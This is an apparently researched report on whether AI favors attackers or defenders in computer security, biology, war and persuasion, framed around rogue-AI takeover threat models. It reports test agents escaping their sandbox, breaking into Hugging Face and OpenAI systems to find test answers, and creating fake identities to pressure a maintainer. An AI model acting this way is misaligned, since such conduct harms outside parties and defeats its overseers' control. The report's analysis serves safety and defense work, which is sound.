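Recovery can work surprisingly well. In 2017 the NotPetya malware wiped out most of the computer network of the shipping company Maersk, which rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. It could do so partly because a power cut in Ghana had kept one copy of a crucial database offline during the attack. Backups within a rogue AI's reach would be less useful, since it could destroy them first. The multiplication above holds only if the layers fail independently, and an AI that brought down communications worldwide would weaken both response and resilience.

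The single-domain claim is therefore weak for attacks that need many visible steps and leave survivors able to rebuild. It is much stronger for a contagious pathogen, because an AI could do most of the preparation in secret and a single release might be enough.

### Why takeover is harder than destruction

An attacker who only wants to wreck civilization can release a pathogen and do nothing more. An AI that wants to rule must also defeat or win over everyone who survives, keep power stations and chip factories running, and stay in control while others try to remove it. If its opponents had a 5 percent chance of removing it each year, it would have only about an 8 percent chance of lasting 50 years. That yearly chance might fall as the AI gained more control, but the early years would still be dangerous for it.

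Mass destruction could make takeover harder. A pandemic would kill the engineers that a rogue AI still needed, unless it had already built or bought robots to replace them.

The simple model applies only to contests that last long enough for the defenders' resources to matter, so it fits a takeover better than the release of a pathogen. Having many AI systems could therefore make a takeover unlikely but still leave people exposed to a disaster that kills a billion.

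Blackmail combines the two dangers. An AI that could destroy a city might demand chips, money or political power in return for not doing so, which would take far less force than conquest. But a threat works only if the victims believe that obeying will spare them, and nuclear-armed states have not conquered the world by threatening it. Governments would also have strong reason to hunt for the AI while they negotiated, so it would need to be somewhere they couldn't find or couldn't attack.

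## Does AI favor attackers or defenders in computer security?

AI currently favors attackers when their targets fix software slowly, and defenders when they can search and repair their own code within days. In the long run defenders will probably gain more, because a program has a limited number of flaws and attackers can't use one that everybody has fixed. Reaching that point could take years, and some computers will never get the fixes because nobody maintains them.

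Computer security is a good test of the premise that defense is about as strong as attack. A rogue AI system would probably have to hack to copy itself, steal money or disable its opponents. In 2026, both attackers and defenders used leading AI models on real software.

### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets somebody make a program do things its owner never intended. An attacker who finds one writes an exploit, a working method of using the flaw, and breaks in. A defender reports the flaw to the program's maintainers, who write a patch that everyone running the program then has to install. Publishing the patch also alerts attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to locate the flaw. Computers without the patch can therefore be in more danger just after it comes out than just before.

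| Step | How AI helps attackers | How AI helps defenders | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | Searches public code and products cheaply | Searches the same code and private code too | Little, with the best current models |
| Exploiting or reporting it | Writes a working attack | Proves that the flaw is real | People checking the reports |
| Patching it | Works out the flaw from the patch | Drafts and tests the patch | Maintainers, who are often volunteers |
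| Installing the patch | Picks out computers that lack it | Helps with testing and scheduling | Downtime, old equipment, neglect |

AI speeds up installing patches much less than it speeds up the earlier steps, and only defenders have to install them. If a hospital takes 43 days to install a patch and attackers take 30 days after its release to write an exploit, the hospital is exposed for 13 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the hospital is exposed for 42 days, and it would have to install the patch within 14 days to bring that back to 13. Writing the patch faster doesn't shorten the exposure, because the hospital's delay begins when the patch is ready.

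In Verizon's latest yearly study of data breaches, organizations took a median of 43 days to fully patch a flaw, up from 32 days a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). They had also fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws on a US government list of those that attackers are known to use, down from 38 percent. Verizon blames the growing number of flaws. AI didn't cause this problem, since Verizon's data end in October 2025, before AI began finding flaws in bulk, but it is adding to it. Microsoft's monthly update in July 2026 covered a record 622 flaws, up from the previous record of 206 in June, according to CyberScoop (2026).

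Some computer owners don't install the patches available to them. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted British hospitals, two months after Microsoft had published a patch that would have stopped it. Other computers never get a patch because the manufacturer has closed or stopped supporting them. Microsoft had ended support for Windows XP in 2014 but still released a patch for it against WannaCry, whereas the owner of an unsupported internet router usually has to replace it. AI can keep finding new flaws in such a router, and none of them will be fixed. A router can't run a large AI model, but a rogue AI system could use one to hide its traffic or reach other computers.

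So far, attackers have become faster without becoming much more successful. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 flaws whose exploitation became known in the first half of 2026, 10 percent more than in the previous six months, while the number of published flaws grew by 45 percent over the same period. The median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days, but attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, roughly as many as in the two previous years. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI.

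These figures are reassuring but preliminary. Evidence of a break-in often appears months later, and the AI models best at hacking were not available to the public for most of that half-year.

### Defenders' advantages

Developers can let defenders use a new model first. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview to organizations such as Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Similarly, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI later limited the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers at first.

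This head start lasts until attackers get a comparable model. UK AISI estimates that this takes four to seven months if they wait for an open-weight one. A company that patches within 43 days can fix many flaws in that time. The head start is much less useful to an organization that leaves most known flaws unfixed or doesn't get early access.

Defenders also know their own systems. A company can give an AI its private source code, design documents and test machines, while an outsider often has only the finished program. The company can then fix the flaws it finds without asking anyone else. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that business customers used the public model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. By then the maintainers of open-source programs had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The defenders' advantage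 is also smaller for open-source programs because attackers can read the code.

Defenders can sometimes remove a whole class of flaws instead of hunting them one at a time. Most of the flaws with public records on Anthropic's disclosure dashboard are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. Languages such as Rust prevent nearly all such errors. Google wrote more and more of its new Android code in these languages, and memory errors fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024. Rewriting old programs has cost too much for most owners, but AI could make it far cheaper.

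Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that code meets a precise specification of what it must and must not do, with a computer checking every step. Researchers did this in 2009 for seL4, the core of a small operating system, but the proof took about 200,000 lines for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. AI can now write many such proofs. However, a proof covers only what people thought to specify. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) warns that machine-checked proofs depend heavily on how people formulate the theorem, and that human experts often have to check that formulation. Faulty hardware, or an owner who gives the password to a stranger, can also compromise a verified program.

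### Tests of AI defense

The largest public test of automated defense was the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Seven of 42 teams reached the final. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organizers planted 63 flaws, most of them modeled on old ones, in real open-source programs. Each team's system then worked for about 143 hours without human help, with $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. A patch earned up to six points, and an input that demonstrated a flaw earned up to two. Late answers earned as little as half the points.

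Together the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent), compared with 37 and 25 percent in the semifinal a year earlier. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that they took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch and cost about $152 per task. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

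These totals combine seven systems, so any one of them may have done worse. The organizers supplied ready-made entry points for testing each program, and no attacker was racing to find the same flaws. The challenge showed that AI could already find and repair flaws cheaply in 2025, but it didn't test the slowest step, which is installing the patches on working computers.

Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent built to look for flaws in real software, has had results that matter more in practice. In October 2024 it found a flaw in SQLite, a database program used on billions of devices. The developers fixed it the same day, before officially releasing the faulty version, so no user had to install a fix. In July 2025 Google reported that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, which only attackers had known about and were preparing to use. Google's intelligence staff had seen signs of the planned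 attack, which helped direct the search. By August Google had announced 20 Big Sleep discoveries, a small number compared with what came the next year.

Within a month of Project Glasswing's launch, Anthropic and roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two versions before. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker run a convincing fake of a bank's website, but the library's maintainers have since patched it.

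Anthropic itself also searched more than a thousand open-source projects for flaws. According to its published running totals (Anthropic, 2026), few of the flaws have reached the end of the process.

| Stage by November 2, 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reported it to the maintainers | 5,087 |
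| The maintainers acknowledged it | 3,635 |
| The maintainers patched it | 629 |

The number reported includes 3,225 flaws that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers without outside review. Maintainers had patched about one in eight of all the reported flaws. Anthropic says human review is the rate-limiting step, and some maintainers asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Once a patch is written, it also has to reach users.

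Critics doubt that the program was as important as Anthropic suggested. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called it a "fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that Anthropic was withholding the details. After nearly five months, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude had rated 91.5 percent of the flaws high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 percent of the same flaws. Eighteen flaws had been fixed before Anthropic reported them. Garrity also found only 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's detailed ledger, although its dashboard showed 421.

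The outside firms confirmed 94 percent of the flaws they reviewed, so most of the discoveries were probably real, but many were less serious than Claude had rated them. Overrated reports use up the time of the people who are already the bottleneck.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence in June and reached different conclusions about two skills. It concluded that Mythos Preview's jump in exploiting flaws was real. It combined about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months), while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead.

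The gain in finding flaws was harder to judge. The number of serious published flaws at 21 organizations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In curl, an unusually well-examined data-transfer program that its maintainers had already searched with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability.

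A jump in AI's ability to exploit flaws helps defenders as well as attackers, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and shows which flaws to fix first. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks found that Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them see which minor flaws mattered. But an attacker can use an exploit immediately, while a defender still has to write a patch and get people to install it. Epoch AI expects that if models like Mythos Preview became widely available, organizations would have to patch much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

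It is also unclear how well Mythos Preview performs against an alert defender. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a significant improvement at simulated multi-step attacks, but Quinn reports that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

### Attacks involving AI and who stopped them

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organizations. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people chose the targets and made the main decisions. A few of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic's staff noticed the activity, banned the accounts and warned the victims, which they could do because the attackers were using Anthropic's own service. Nobody could have closed an account if the group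 had run an open-weight model on its own computers. Fox notes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the International AI Safety Report treated AI hacking as largely hypothetical in 2025 but described real, partly autonomous attacks by states in 2026.

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though no one had told them to. Hugging Face and OpenAI, the agents' developer, have both published accounts of the break-in. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of an unreleased research model and of GPT-5.6 Sol, with some safeguards turned off, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. On July 8 the agents got out. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. Between July 11 and 13 they ran code on 41 of its data-processing workers, copied four private code repositories and gained administrator control of one group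 of its machines.

Hugging Face detected the break-in itself. Its monitoring software uses a language model to separate real warnings from routine noise, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Its staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. On July 16, Hugging Face announced the attack, though it still didn't know who was behind it.

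OpenAI had missed several warnings. An alert on June 27 led its staff to the agents' unusual activity, but they decided the test could continue. On July 5 they found that agents had taken over an internal service and shut it down, and two days later they resumed the hacking tests. OpenAI did not link its models to the attack on Hugging Face and begin to contain them until July 20, after another alert. Hugging Face's defenses detected the rogue agents before OpenAI understood what they had done, which is how supporters of the many-AIs argument expect defense to work, but they did so only once the agents were inside.

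Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. A model some months behind the best was good enough to reconstruct an attack that a stronger, unreleased model had led. But repairing the damage was easier than preventing it, and a victim without its own expensive chips might have had no usable model.

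UK AISI had a similar incident later that month while testing seven models on a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents acted against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

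A human maintainer refused the code. On July 28 the institute's security monitoring separately flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. They found no harm, but admitted that several cases came close and that avoiding harm had depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier. Nobody had built monitoring to watch the test as it ran, so it was the institute's general monitoring that caught the agent.

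Both incidents happened under conditions that made bad behavior more likely. The testers had turned off safeguards, and some tasks were impossible or seemed impossible to the agents. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this kind of test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. UK AISI could not tell at first whether Mythos 5 believed its target was real. In October, the institute reported that it had replayed the scenario and that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

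In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism's report on Binance's own investigation, the hackers prepared for months, and their preparation included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that this was not a new kind of AI crime, because the tool belonged to Binance and none of the other steps needed AI. He said the new element was the victim's use of AI, not the attacker's.

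If Segal is right, the theft is weak evidence that AI makes attackers stronger, but better evidence that a company's own AI gives them another way in. Garrity's figures for early 2026 also support the second conclusion, since they include 28 exploited flaws in AI products. Companies often give these products access to sensitive data and important systems, so an AI that they install for defense can become a target.

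AI has also helped stop crimes that don't exploit software flaws. At one bank in Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview helped detect and block a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography keeps data secret and proves who sent it. Many programs use the same few algorithms, so a weakness in one can't be fixed by patching a single product. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described two attacks that researchers found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use.

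On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. They told the US government before the public, named no algorithms and kept their methods secret. They say they see no immediate threat to the public and that the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed to The Record that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use. The Financial Times reported that it does not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

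For defenders, this was close to the best way such a discovery could happen. The finders wanted the systems to survive, warned the right people and had replacements available, whereas criminals would have kept quiet. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted in July, had already argued that this is the best time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because the world is changing to new algorithms anyway and can test them before relying on them. He made an exception for a future in which AI undermines all the hard mathematical problems that cryptography needs.

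The weak point is replacement, which takes months even for companies with unusual expertise and money. Both companies now plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027, up to seven months after the announcement. Other developers are only months behind them, and a third company could probably find weaknesses too, since two already did so separately and everyone now knows there is something to find.

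Most organizations will take much longer. In 2005, researchers published a serious attack on SHA-1, an algorithm for checking that data is unaltered. Others demonstrated the attack in practice in 2017, and the US standards agency has given the government until the end of 2030 to stop using SHA-1. Replacing an algorithm also can't protect secrets that somebody has already copied. If the new weaknesses affect encryption rather than signatures, a spy agency that recorded messages years ago might be able to read them even after everyone has switched algorithms.

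### The short run

On August 27, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than a hundred other companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) mentions hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. Some of these companies sell AI security tools, so they have a reason to stress the danger, but one of their worries, that organizations are slow to patch their software, is well documented.

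Over the next few years, attackers probably have the advantage against targets like hospitals, because AI has cut the cost of developing exploits much faster than hospitals have improved at installing patches. The limited rise in exploitation through June 2026 suggests that this advantage hasn't yet produced a wave of break-ins, perhaps because attackers already had more unpatched flaws than they could use.

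Large technology companies are in a much better position because they had Mythos Preview first and can patch their own systems quickly. This matters for takeover because they own most of the chips that a rogue AI would need to run many copies of itself. But they are still vulnerable. During the July tests, OpenAI's agents also gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research systems, partly by using a recently published Linux flaw that had not been patched on one of the machines. The agents started inside the company, as a misaligned system under development would.

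In the simple model of attackers and defenders, this means k, the amount of defense needed to cancel one unit of attack, is high for a neglected water plant and much lower for a well-run cloud provider. A rogue AI could do serious harm by attacking the plant without getting much closer to taking power.

### The long run

Defenders have better prospects once AI can find nearly every flaw in a program before release. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, better tools help attackers at first and defenders later. curl may already be close to the later stage, since a much stronger AI model found only one minor flaw in it. Searching later versions of Firefox would test this prediction. If equally thorough searches find far fewer than 271 flaws, Mozilla is running out of flaws to find. If the number stays high, new code is adding flaws as fast as people remove them.

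Programmers now use AI to write far more code than before, and AI-built software may share flaws that AI reviewers miss. Attackers can also break in without exploiting software flaws by deceiving employees, as the sham interviews at Binance showed. Hacking would therefore still be possible if software had no flaws, but an attacker would need a new deception for each organization instead of one exploit that works on a million computers.

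The advantage to defenders also depends on decisions that AI can't make for them. Software companies would have to install updates automatically, and owners would have to replace devices that no longer receive them. Governments have begun to push for both. Garrity notes that the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued one directive in 2026 about network devices that their makers no longer support, and another that recommends patching the most dangerous flaws within three days, compared with Verizon's median of 43 days.

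## Does AI favor attackers or defenders in biology, war and persuasion?

In biology, the attacker has the advantage once a contagious pathogen is released, because the pathogen copies itself while defenders must make and deliver every dose of vaccine. So far AI has helped people much more with biological knowledge than with laboratory work, and the difficulty of that work still stops most would-be attackers. In war, AI strengthens both sides, and who gains more depends on the kind of fighting. In persuasion, AI can change people's opinions in experiments, but propagandists who use it often struggle to find an audience.

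Four questions help judge each domain: what an attack needs, what a defense needs, how fast each side can act, and what AI changes.

### Why biology favors attackers

An attacker needs a dangerous pathogen and the skill to produce it, while defenders need to notice the outbreak, identify its cause, slow its spread and protect billions of people. For a contagious pathogen, k (the defense needed to cancel one unit of attack) is very large, because infected people spread it without further effort by the attacker. If each case infects three others, a single case leads to about 59,000 new ones in the tenth round of infection.

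Covid-19 shows how fast defenders can respond to a new virus. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on January 11, 2020, and Moderna had designed a vaccine two days later. British and American regulators authorized their first vaccines in December, when the official death count worldwide had reached about 1.5 million. Trials and manufacturing took nearly all of those eleven months, so an AI that designed the vaccine in an hour would have saved about two days.

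Producing a pathogen is also hard, which is the main reason biological attacks are rare. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had plenty of money and some trained scientists, attempted several biological attacks, none of which killed anyone. The danger from AI depends largely on whether it can supply what groups like this lacked.

### Knowledge and laboratory skill

AI already has much of the relevant biological knowledge. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR. *ABC-Bench* (2026) found that AI agents matched or exceeded experts at practical tasks such as using biology software and writing instructions for a laboratory robot.

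Novices can use some of this knowledge. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. Most said the models' safeguards gave them little difficulty. The models often scored higher on their own than the novices who used them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them.

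Laboratory work is different because it takes manual skill and the judgment to see why something has failed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public test of whether AI can make up for a lack of both. In mid-2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on harmless tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use the best AI models of the time, without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 had only the internet.

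Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) finished the core tasks. The individual task with the biggest difference was growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without, though this difference could have been due to chance. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial rules out a huge benefit from those models but not a moderate one. Only nine people finished, too few to detect a small difference. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

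Bad advice from the AI may explain part of the result, which many people took as proof that lack of skill is the main barrier. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back through the participants' chats and notebooks. In one task, participants had to choose the right materials and method before starting the lab work. The original analysis found that 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials, and only 12 of them completed the task, a success rate of 21 percent. But only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method. Among those 29, the success rate was 41 percent, so lack of hands-on skill was less of a problem than it had seemed.

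Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger benefit. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the company is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

Planning an attack on paper needs no laboratory skill, but novices still do badly at it. In November 2026 Reflection published a small trial in which 20 novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, half with its Beam model and half with the Chinese model Kimi K3. Nine of the ten using Beam and eight of the ten using Kimi scored zero. The trial compared the models only with each other, so it can't show how much either one helped.

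In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, an Amazon study, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) compared people who used AI with people who did not. Participants with a little scientific training planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. The researchers confirmed a material benefit from AI only for radiological weapons.

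Trained biologists may gain more from AI than novices because they can ask better questions and spot wrong answers. In 2026 Anthropic tested 33 doctoral-level biologists on virology and on planning a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with AI scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, though even the best plans were not fully viable. There are far fewer experts than novices, but experts already have hands-on skill.

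Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) concluded in their review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, that AI mostly helps with digital tasks, while physical work remains a substantial barrier. They found no published case of researchers making a new human pathogen designed by AI. However, AI has designed complete viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of them worked. In another experiment, an AI-controlled robot grew cells about as well as people do.

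Robots matter because the barrier that stops novices may not stop a rogue AI. The AI has expert knowledge but can't do physical lab work itself, so it would have to deceive or pay a skilled person or get access to an automated laboratory. The trials with novices provide little evidence about how hard that would be.

### DNA-synthesis screening

Defenders have a good opportunity to stop a biological attack when the attacker tries to turn a design on a computer into a physical molecule. Many laboratories buy made-to-order DNA from outside companies. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Screening can therefore stop an attacker even if AI has given them all the knowledge they need.

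Screening is cheap enough to be widespread. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) lists several free screening programs and reports that many companies already screen voluntarily and favor a legal requirement. But even if companies with 90 percent of the market screened their orders, an attacker could go to one of the others. Like the border wall in Garfinkel and Dafoe's example, screening becomes much more useful as the last gaps close.

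The United States has been slow to close them. In 2024 the government required scientists with federal life-science funding to buy DNA only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules within 90 days, but more than 400 days later the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) complained in a letter that no new version had appeared. A new policy came out in autumn 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, it too covers only federally funded science, so a private buyer can still look for a company that doesn't screen.

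A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 would close this gap. It would make every company selling synthetic genes screen both orders and customers (National Law Review, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). The heads of AI companies urged Congress in June to require screening (Improve the News, *AI CEOs Back DNA Rules to Limit AI-Aided Bioweapons Risk*), but Congress has not passed such a law.

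The European Commission has also put screening into a proposed biotechnology law, and Britain has said it will consider a requirement, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026). In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) suggests that the United States could spread the practice without a treaty, because foreign companies would have to screen in order to sell to American customers.

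AI could also weaken screening. Many screening programs look for similarity to known threats, and Chan and colleagues warn that AI can design sequences that look different but do the same thing. Screeners can respond by using AI to predict what a sequence does. They also need to cover desktop machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA. Even perfect screening wouldn't stop a laboratory employee from taking a pathogen from work.

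### Detecting and containing an outbreak

If prevention fails, early detection matters a great deal. If cases double every five days, an outbreak found 30 days sooner is one sixty-fourth the size. Laboratories can look for new pathogens by sequencing all the genetic material in samples from wastewater or travelers, and AI can help pick out unfamiliar sequences. This works only if somebody has paid for regular sampling before the outbreak begins.

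Protective equipment and clean indoor air can help even when defenders don't know what the pathogen is. If each case would normally infect three people, defenders must prevent two-thirds of infections to stop the outbreak from growing. Ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light might prevent a third, and good masks might prevent half of the rest. Each case would then infect 3 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1 other person. But these measures do little against a disease that spreads through food or touch, and they require equipment in millions of buildings.

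Vaccines and drugs come later. The 100 Days Mission, an international plan, aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. An unchecked outbreak that doubles every five days would grow about a millionfold in that time. Faster drug design is therefore most useful alongside masks and clean air, which slow the spread while vaccines and drugs are tested and manufactured.

*Deterrence by Resilience* (Harvard's Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) covers prevention, detection, attribution, response and resilience. As the title suggests, a country that can absorb an attack gives enemies less reason to launch one. Resilience might not deter a rogue AI or a group that wants as many deaths as possible, but it would still reduce deaths.

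Biology could eventually favor defenders if these protections were in place everywhere. But installing them is slow, as it is with software patches, and AI speeds it up very little. If AI and robots replace laboratory skill before the buildings and stockpiles are ready, there may be a dangerous period in which many more people can attack.

### Drones and the cost of stopping them

War involves many contests at once, and AI may favor attack in some and defense in others. In a preliminary assessment for the research institute RAND, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) examine four of these contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and hacking against defending networks. They suggest that the US military might have to change how it operates to benefit fully from AI.

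Drones are the clearest case of quantity against quality. A long-range Russian attack drone costs very roughly $40,000, while one Patriot interceptor missile costs about $4 million. If defenders fire one Patriot at each drone, k is about 100, and they will run out of missiles or money first. Ukraine has responded with interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars. Even if stopping one attack drone takes two interceptors at $4,000 each, k falls to 0.2. AI guidance improves both kinds of drone, because a drone that recognizes its target can keep going after jamming cuts its radio link.

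On the ground in Ukraine, drones have mostly helped defenders, because they spot and hit troops who leave cover to advance. But in June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into Russia in trucks and used them to attack bomber bases, one of them more than 4,000 kilometers from the front. Cheap drones seem to favor defenders along a well-watched front line, but favor attackers against valuable targets that nobody expected to need protection.

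### Hidden nuclear forces and missile defense

Nuclear deterrence requires that some weapons survive a surprise attack, which is why countries hide them on submarines and mobile launchers. AI could help an attacker find them by combining satellite images, radar and underwater sensors. It could also help the defender plan routes and design decoys. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, published in June 2026, argues that an attack on all of a rival's nuclear forces is physically possible but has so far been prohibitively expensive, and that a large lead in AI might change this.

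In the article's missile defense example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so k is 10 and the attacker can afford to build more missiles than the defender can stop. Missile defense can also help a country that strikes first, because it then has to stop only the weapons that survived its strike.

In the earlier example, a first strike that destroyed 95 percent of 300 warheads left 15. If the attacker's interceptors had a 90 percent chance of stopping each one, they would have about a 21 percent chance of stopping all 15. If AI raised the success of the first strike to 99 percent, three warheads would be left, and the chance of stopping all three would be 73 percent. The attacker would still have a more than one-in-four chance of losing at least one city. Its leaders would also have to trust untested estimates, because they couldn't rehearse the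 whole operation.

### Faster decisions

AI can sort sensor data and suggest targets in seconds, which helps a ship under attack from dozens of drones. It is more dangerous when leaders are deciding whether a nuclear attack has begun. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm. If two rivals automate their responses because each fears the other will act first, they leave little time for such judgments.

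Better software also doesn't guarantee a better army. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, argues that social, organizational and cultural factors will help determine how much AI shifts the military balance. In 1940, for example, France and its allies had more tanks than Germany, but the German army concentrated its tanks and used them far more effectively. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, add that AI will affect the economic resources behind a country's power and its government's ability to understand what is happening.

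Some AI tools help both attackers and defenders. Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026), in *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, note that AI can improve detection and crisis response while also making more sophisticated weapons possible. Little is known about the overall balance, and they propose a list of questions for research.

### Why an advantage for attack weakens peace

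When attack has the advantage, even a country that wants nothing from its neighbor may start a war out of fear. Suppose a country values peace and victory at 1 each and defeat at 0, so it gains nothing by fighting. It wins 70 percent of the time if it strikes first and 30 percent if its rival does. Let p be the chance that the rival will attack if the country waits. Striking first is worth 0.7, and waiting is worth (1 − p) + 0.3p. The country is better off striking first if p is above about 43 percent.

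| Chance of winning if the country strikes first | Chance of winning if the rival strikes first | Fear of attack (p) above which striking first pays |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Never |
| 70% | 30% | 43% |
| 90% | 10% | 11% |

Each country also knows that the other is making this calculation, which raises both countries' estimates of p. The example leaves out the damage of war, which would make both more cautious, and talks between them, which could reduce their fear.

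This matters for defense against a rogue AI, even one with no weapons of its own. States that fear one another will aim their defensive AI at each other and be reluctant to share warnings. In the simple model, those resources no longer count toward D, the resources defenders can use against the rogue. The rogue might also provoke a war, for example by faking evidence of an attack.

### How well AI persuades

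A propagandist needs a message, a way to reach people and some of their trust. Defenders need people to hear and believe better information. A false story can spread in hours, before anyone has checked it. Most of the damage is reversible because people can change their minds, but an election result or a declaration of war is much harder to undo.

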